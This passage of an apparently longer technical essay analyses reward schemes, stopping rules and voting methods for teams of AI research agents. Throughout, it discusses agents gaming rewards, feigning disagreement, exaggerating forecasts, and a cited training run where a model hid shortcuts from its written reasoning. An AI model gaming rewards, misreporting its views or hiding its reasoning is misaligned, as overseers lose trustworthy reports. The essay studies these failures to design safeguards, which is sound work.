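| 1,000 with a 30% chance | 275 | 87% | 194 | 99% |

Pursuing long shots can still make sense, because 16 unexpected truths may be worth more than 240 predictable ones. The harm comes from treating all 65 results as established, especially if other agents build on them.

A reward can make the problem worse by attracting agents to hypotheses that have no chance of being true. Suppose an ordinary discovery pays 1, a minority discovery pays 6, and the operator pays after a single successful test. An agent that tests an ordinary hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true expects to earn 0.275. A worthless minority hypothesis still passes 5% of the time, so an agent that tests one expects to earn more, 6 × 0.05 = 0.30.

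If the operator pays only after a second independent test, an agent earns 0.194 on average from the ordinary hypothesis and only 0.015 from the worthless one. But it earns only 0.092 from a minority hypothesis with a 2% chance of being true, so agents will also avoid sincere but unlikely hypotheses. To make these competitive, the operator would have to pay about 13 times the ordinary price for a confirmed minority discovery. That is expensive, but about 84% of the discoveries bought at that price would be true, and agents would still earn only about 0.03 from worthless hypotheses.

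Only the 65 hypotheses that passed the first round need a second test, so the second round adds just 6.5% to the number of tests. But it would reject about three of the 16 true discoveries, so the operator might use a larger second test to lose fewer of them.

The second test has to be independent. Suppose half of the 49 false discoveries come from a bug in shared code, and the agent that checks them uses the same code. Those false discoveries pass again, so only about a third of the confirmed discoveries are true, instead of 84%. Checks by a copy of the same model with the same data and software may therefore add little protection.

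Agents can also raise the error rate by trying many analyses and reporting the best. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is about 40%, so about 393 of the 980 false long shots pass. Even if all 20 true ones pass, fewer than 5% of the discoveries are true. The operator needs a record of every attempt, and each agent should specify its main analysis before it sees the results.

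An operator can estimate how many minority discoveries are true from the share that pass a second test. With the same power and error rate as before,

share that are true = (share that pass again − 0.05) / 0.75

For example, if 30% pass again, only about a third of the original discoveries were true. If this share is much lower for minority discoveries than for others, the operator should raise the standard of evidence before raising the reward.

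### Paying agents to state what they do not hold

As the earlier forecasting example showed, a bonus for stated disagreement gives agents a reason to misreport their views, and training on that bonus would make them do so more often. Misreporting harms the operator as well as the other agents, because the people who supervise research agents rely partly on their reports.

A small experimental training run at Google offers a parallel. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from the accompanying safety report. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without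 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

The penalty changed what the model wrote more than what it did. A dissent reward could have a similar effect, with agents announcing disagreement while doing the same work as everyone else. But the run does not prove this, because it punished admissions in a model's reasoning, whereas a dissent reward would reinforce claims made to other agents. It also does not show whether a model that learned to feign disagreement in research would become less honest elsewhere.

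Agents may be feigning dissent if they disagree in public but give the majority's answer in private, which is the reverse of withholding, or if they argue for one hypothesis and spend their compute on another. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, such misleading statements would also make it harder for a correct minority to grow. The operator should keep private answers out of the reward, since agents would otherwise have a reason to misreport those too.

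Defenders of advocacy can reply that arguing for a view one does not hold is not always dishonest. Lawyers aren't generally considered liars for arguing a client's case, and Dang and Bright defend scientists who publish conclusions they don't believe. A label such as "assigned to argue for this hypothesis" would make the agent's role clear. But Nemeth's experiments suggest that such a label may remove much of the argument's benefit, at least for human audiences. Without the label, the argument may be more persuasive, but the audience will mistake it for a sincere opinion.

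Rewarding agents for work avoids this dilemma, because an agent can truthfully write, "I give this hypothesis a 10% chance, and I am testing it because nobody else is." But agents that compete for grants may still exaggerate the chances of their own proposals. Suppose the operator deducts the squared error of each agent's forecast from its reward once the result is known. An agent that believes a hypothesis has a 10% chance but reports 40% increases its expected loss by (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09. If the exaggeration wins a grant worth 0.5, the agent still gains overall. The operator can reduce this incentive by using other agents' estimates and the register of current work to choose neglected hypotheses, and by using the applicant's forecast only to check its judgement afterwards.

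## Ending the disagreement and checking whether it paid

Dissent is useful only if the group can later settle on an answer. An operator therefore needs one rule for when to stop the debate and another for which answer to accept. The operator should choose both rules before testing a dissent reward, because a group with a poor rule can discard whatever the dissent produced.

### Stopping when everyone agrees

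The simplest rule is to stop when the agents are unanimous. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often this goes wrong. Three different models answered ten-option questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects, then revised their answers over three rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

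By the last round the agents were unanimous on 4,020 questions, including those they had agreed on from the start, and they were wrong on 586 of them, or 14.6%. These errors are probably not all collapses, since some debates must have started with a wrong majority. This rate therefore shows how risky it is to trust unanimity, rather than how much harm the discussion did.

Unanimity is even weaker evidence when the agents have a lot in common. *ECMR* (2026), which describes a program that decides what a debating group should do next, warns against stopping on agreement when agents share a model family, prompt, sources or tools. Most groups of research agents share at least one of these.

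### Answering or asking a person

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that considers the agents' confidence as well as whether they agree. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a shortlist of answers with a chosen probability, here 95%, of including the right one.

1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages the agents' figures.
2. The program does the same for a set of calibration questions with known answers, and notes the average probability that the agents gave each right answer.
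3. It sets a threshold that about 95% of those right answers reach.
4. For a new question, it puts every option that reaches the threshold on a shortlist.
5. If the shortlist has one option, the system gives that answer. If it has several, a person receives the shortlist and decides. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

With 99 calibration questions, for example, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the probabilities the agents assigned to the right answers. If a new question comes from the same source, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the right answer misses the shortlist at most 5% of the time. This works even if the agents are overconfident, because their confident mistakes lower the threshold.

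Suppose all three agents favour option A, and their average probabilities are 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and less than 0.01 for each of the others. In mathematics, the threshold after the last round was 0.26, so the system would answer A. In physics it was 0.027, so B would stay on the shortlist and a person would decide.

After the last round, the method flagged 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers for a person to check, but it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers. A person would have to check about 1,095 right answers to catch about 480 wrong ones. About 4.3% of the unanimous answers that the method did not flag were wrong.

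The amount of work left to a person depends heavily on the subject. When the system answered as soon as only one option remained, it handled 98.2% of the mathematics questions but only 6.2% of the law questions. The law shortlists still averaged 6.9 of the ten options in the last round, which would hardly help the person deciding. In mathematics the method sent almost no questions to a person, but it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous errors.

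A simpler rule, flagging every question where the top average probability was below 0.95, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors but also flagged 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. The conformal method's advantages over this rule are its shortlist and its guarantee. The guarantee holds only on average, for a round chosen in advance, and for new questions that resemble the calibration questions, but research questions often don't resemble earlier ones.

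The guarantee also does not cover a system that stops as soon as a round ends with a single option. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tries to solve this problem. After each round, the system compares the debate with similar earlier ones and calculates a lower limit on the chance that the answer is right. If the limit is high enough, the system answers. If not, it continues to another round, or asks a person when no rounds remain.

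### Stopping on evidence

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts Abraham Wald's test for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents agree. A program divides the probability of that score if the agents have usefully converged by its probability if they have not, then multiplies the ratios from all rounds so far. For target error rates of 5%, the debate stops when the product reaches 19 or falls to 1/19.

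On school mathematics problems, the rule usually stopped the debate after one round. It used 4.06 model calls per problem and reached 97.0% accuracy, while a fixed five-round debate used 15 calls and reached 99.0%. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the judge's scores barely predicted whether the agreed answer was right. The rule ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of these questions and used 2.1 times as many model calls as the fixed debate, with about the same accuracy. An operator should therefore test whether agreement predicts correctness on questions with known answers before using it to stop debates.

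Research agents can apply Wald's test to experimental results instead. In the earlier example, method B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, so each success or failure changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. The trials stop when the odds have changed by a factor of at least 19, which happens once successes and failures differ by eight. This rule gives the right answer about 96% of the time and needs about 37 trials on average. The group in that example gave up on B after eight successes and twelve failures, a difference of four, so under this rule the trials would have continued. The operator would have had to assign someone to run them, since every agent doubted B by then.

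### Majority votes and held-out tests

Once the group stops debating, it usually chooses an answer by majority vote. Condorcet's theorem covers votes between two options. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for several options, showing that with enough samples from a model, the vote almost certainly picks the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 1,000 samples would pick the right answer less than 0.1% of the time.

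In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting on yes-or-no questions with five openly available models. They took 25 samples from each model and combined them in five ways, including weighting votes by stated confidence. No method was consistently more accurate than a single sample. They argue that extra samples help when something outside the models, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can filter out the wrong answers.

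Where such a check exists, the operator can choose the answer that scores best on a held-out test, which uses data the agents have not seen. But the winner of a noisy test is partly lucky. Suppose eight methods are equally good, and each score has a typical random error of one point. The best score will be about 1.4 points too high on average, or about 2.2 points with 50 methods. A reward that leads agents to submit more methods will increase this overestimate, so the operator should test the winner again on fresh data before reporting its score.

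### When a lone agent should prevail

A vote can also go wrong if it counts strong and weak agents equally. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for agents whose errors are independent. On a question with two options, an agent that is right with probability *x* should have a weight of ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The stronger agent should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones but not six.

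The operator can estimate these weights without an answer key, because the pattern of agreement between models over many questions shows roughly how accurate each one is. With four models on MMLU, the weighted vote was right 90.4% of the time and a plain majority 89.3%. The best single model was right 91.0% of the time, but nobody could have identified it without the answers.

These weights stay the same for every question, while *Minority Sentinel* decides case by case whether to overturn a two-to-one vote. Its three agents come from different companies and act as a rigorous auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. They answer alone and then debate for two rounds, stating each time whether they have changed their answers and why.

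The system then describes each split debate with 22 features. Ten record how the agents argued, such as whether the lone agent held its position and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. Four describe the votes. For the remaining eight, GPT-4o assesses the quality of the arguments without seeing the correct answer. A program that combines many small decision trees uses these features to estimate the probability that the lone agent is right. The system overturns the majority vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the system overturns at most 5% of correct majorities.

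| Who decides the 686 split votes | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| *Minority Sentinel* | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The system corrected only 22% of the wrong majorities, but it gained accuracy because it rarely intervened without good reason. It did best on school mathematics, where all eleven of its interventions were right. Without the eight GPT-4o features, the gain fell only to 1.4 points, so most of the useful information is in how the agents argue.

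The gain may be partly luck. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six benchmarks, using the same predictions they used to calculate the result, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. With a single threshold for all six, the gain was 1.1 points. The system also has to learn from debates with known outcomes. For research agents, its estimate might be more useful for choosing which minority hypothesis to test next than for overturning a vote.

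A language model trained for this job may do it better than GPT-4o did. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read several solutions and write a final one. They rewarded it for correct answers and trained it on a balanced mix of easy problems, where the majority was right, and hard ones, where only a minority was. The trained model beat majority voting on several benchmarks. The contrast with GPT-4o suggests that a judge needs training on both kinds of problem, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

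### The surprisingly popular rule

Another way to overturn a majority is to ask everyone to predict how the others will vote, and then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy call this answer "surprisingly popular" in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017).

Suppose ten people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Eight wrongly say yes, and on average they expect 95% of people to agree. The other two know the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% said yes, so "no" was more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly picks it.

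The rule works because people who know the truth can often foresee the majority's mistake, while those who are mistaken don't expect to be contradicted. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule with people on 490 questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

In one of their studies, art professionals judging a $100,000 artwork each had about a 30% chance of recognising it as expensive, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. An unusual research hypothesis may lose votes in the same way, because every agent has read the same literature that makes it look unlikely.

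At least three research groups have tested the rule on language models or in simulations of them, with mostly poor results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that it pointed towards the right answer on some benchmarks and away from it on others. On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the right answer.

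Ai and colleagues prove that when agents err independently and do better than guessing, the rule should do worse than a majority vote, measured by how far the right answer leads. In their simulation of four such agents choosing between two options, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and a majority vote 85.1%. A reversed version, which uses the predictions agents would have made had they answered differently, was right 90.5% of the time. It also beat the majority vote on three real sets of questions, but by about a point or less.

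In the third test, from Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code-review items. The rule was about one point less accurate than a majority vote, but its confidence was better calibrated, meaning closer to how often it was right. It may therefore be more useful for deciding when to ask a person than for choosing an answer.

The rule works only if a minority knows both the truth and what mistake the others are making, and copies of one model rarely include such a minority. A research agent that has run an experiment nobody else has seen would qualify, but it could just publish the result.

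Discussion can also distort the predictions. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy, but after a discussion full of conformity the opponents estimated that share at only 42% to 66%, depending on the model. Opposition would then look surprisingly popular whether or not it was right. An operator trying the rule should collect answers and predictions before any discussion. Agents rewarded when their minority answer wins should not make the predictions, because they could help it win by predicting few votes for it.

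### When to keep a minority report

An operator often has to act before the evidence is decisive. A minority report records the strongest rejected hypothesis beside the chosen answer. It gives the rejected hypothesis's estimated probability, the evidence for it, and the experiment that would change the decision. The conformal method's shortlist is a basic version, because it includes the other options that remain plausible.

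A report is worth keeping when no test has separated the two hypotheses and later work will depend on the choice between them. Suppose the rejected hypothesis still has a 15% chance of being right, and a test to settle the matter takes 100 GPU-hours. If a wrong choice would waste 500 GPU-hours, the test would save only 75 on average, so it is not worth running yet. If a later project would waste 2,000 GPU-hours on a wrong choice, the expected saving rises to 300. The test is then worth running, and the operator can find it in the report.

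The operator can delete the report on a hypothesis once a decisive test has refuted it. A hypothesis that predicts the same results as the chosen answer doesn't need a report, since no experiment could distinguish the two. A unanimous group may still need a report, and the agents' first private answers are the best source for it.

### A trial with four arms

None of these rules can show whether a dissent reward was worthwhile. That requires a trial on problems whose answers the operator knows and the agents don't, with the equal-compute comparison that Research City still lacks. The operator would give each problem to teams working under four arrangements.

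| Arm | How the agents work | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | They see none of one another's work | Correct final answers |
| Assigned directions | They share results, and each starts on a different hypothesis | Correct final answers |
| Reward for difference | They share results and choose their own work | The same, plus a bonus for testing what few others are testing |
| Reward for verified unique results | They share results and choose their own work | The same, plus a bonus for a result that no other agent has found and that passes an independent test |

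Every team should have the same total compute, including what it uses for judging and verification. If the operator trains agents on a reward, the training compute also counts, spread over the number of problems the agents will later work on. All the arms should use the same rules for stopping and for choosing an answer, since changing only the selection rule greatly altered the comparison between teams in Shi and colleagues' work on equation discovery. An operator with the resources for a fifth arm should add agents that share results but receive no assignments or bonus, to show what happens without intervention.

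The main outcome is discovery, the share of problems on which the team chooses the right answer. The other outcomes help explain why that share changes.

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Problems on which at least one agent tested the right hypothesis |
| Collapses and corrections | Right first majorities that ended wrong, and wrong ones that ended right |
| False discoveries | Reported results that fail a fresh test by the operator |
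| Time to settle | Agent-hours until the stopping rule ends the search |
| Change of conclusion | Objections that predict a different experimental result from the majority's |

In the trial, someone who doesn't know which arm a team belongs to should record the agents' conclusions, because comparing the agents' wording cannot measure a change of conclusion. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) studied agents that agreed on answers to medical questions. In one example, three agents correctly recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works. On one set of questions, debate lowered the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the reasoning also became less similar. The fall may partly reflect the loss of harder questions, because Wang and Yang left out any question on which no two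 agents agreed.

### How many problems the trial needs

Suppose teams in one arm solve 60% of problems, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 70% in another. With 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size) and a 5% significance level, each arm needs about 356 problems:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. Four arms would need 1,424 team runs. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would take 82 problems per arm, while a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,471.

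A small trial could easily miss a real benefit. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies of their own rule, each with 50 problems and 30 people, and the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 40% of the studies.

The figure of 356 refers to problems rather than agents, because agents on the same team influence one another. It also applies to a single comparison, which the operator should name in advance. The most useful comparison is probably between rewarding verified unique results and assigning directions, since assigning directions is cheaper. Testing all six pairs of arms, with a strict correction for the added risk of false alarms, would take about 550 problems per arm.

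Giving every arm the same problems can reduce the number of problems needed. The operator then compares only the problems that one arm solved and the other did not, as Liu did with the code-review items. If the reward arm alone solves 20% of the problems and the other arm alone solves 10%, about 234 problems in total are enough.

Training can further increase the number of problems needed. A single training run may turn out unusually well or badly, so the operator needs several for each reward. If outcomes within a training run have a correlation of just 0.01, the formula for effective voters implies that an arm with five runs needs about 1,220 problems to provide as much information as 356 independent ones, while an arm with 20 runs needs about 430.

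### Results that would count against the reward

With 356 problems per arm, the margin of error on the difference between two arms is about seven percentage points. If the reward arm leads the assigned-directions arm by less than three points, the trial rules out a ten-point benefit at the usual level of confidence. The operator should then use assigned directions, unless a smaller gain would still be worth the extra work. A five-point lead would be inconclusive, because the true difference could be anywhere from −2 to 12 points.

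If coverage rose but discovery did not, that would also count against the way the operator is using the reward. Agents would be testing the right hypothesis more often, but the group would be failing to recognise it, so the operator should improve verification before rewarding agents for more variety.

Even if the reward led to more discoveries, it would fail if false discoveries rose so much that checking them took more compute than the extra discoveries were worth. It would also fail if the corrections it lost outweighed the collapses it prevented. If the reward for difference produced many more objections but hardly any that predicted a different experimental result, the operator would be rewarding differences in wording and should stop.
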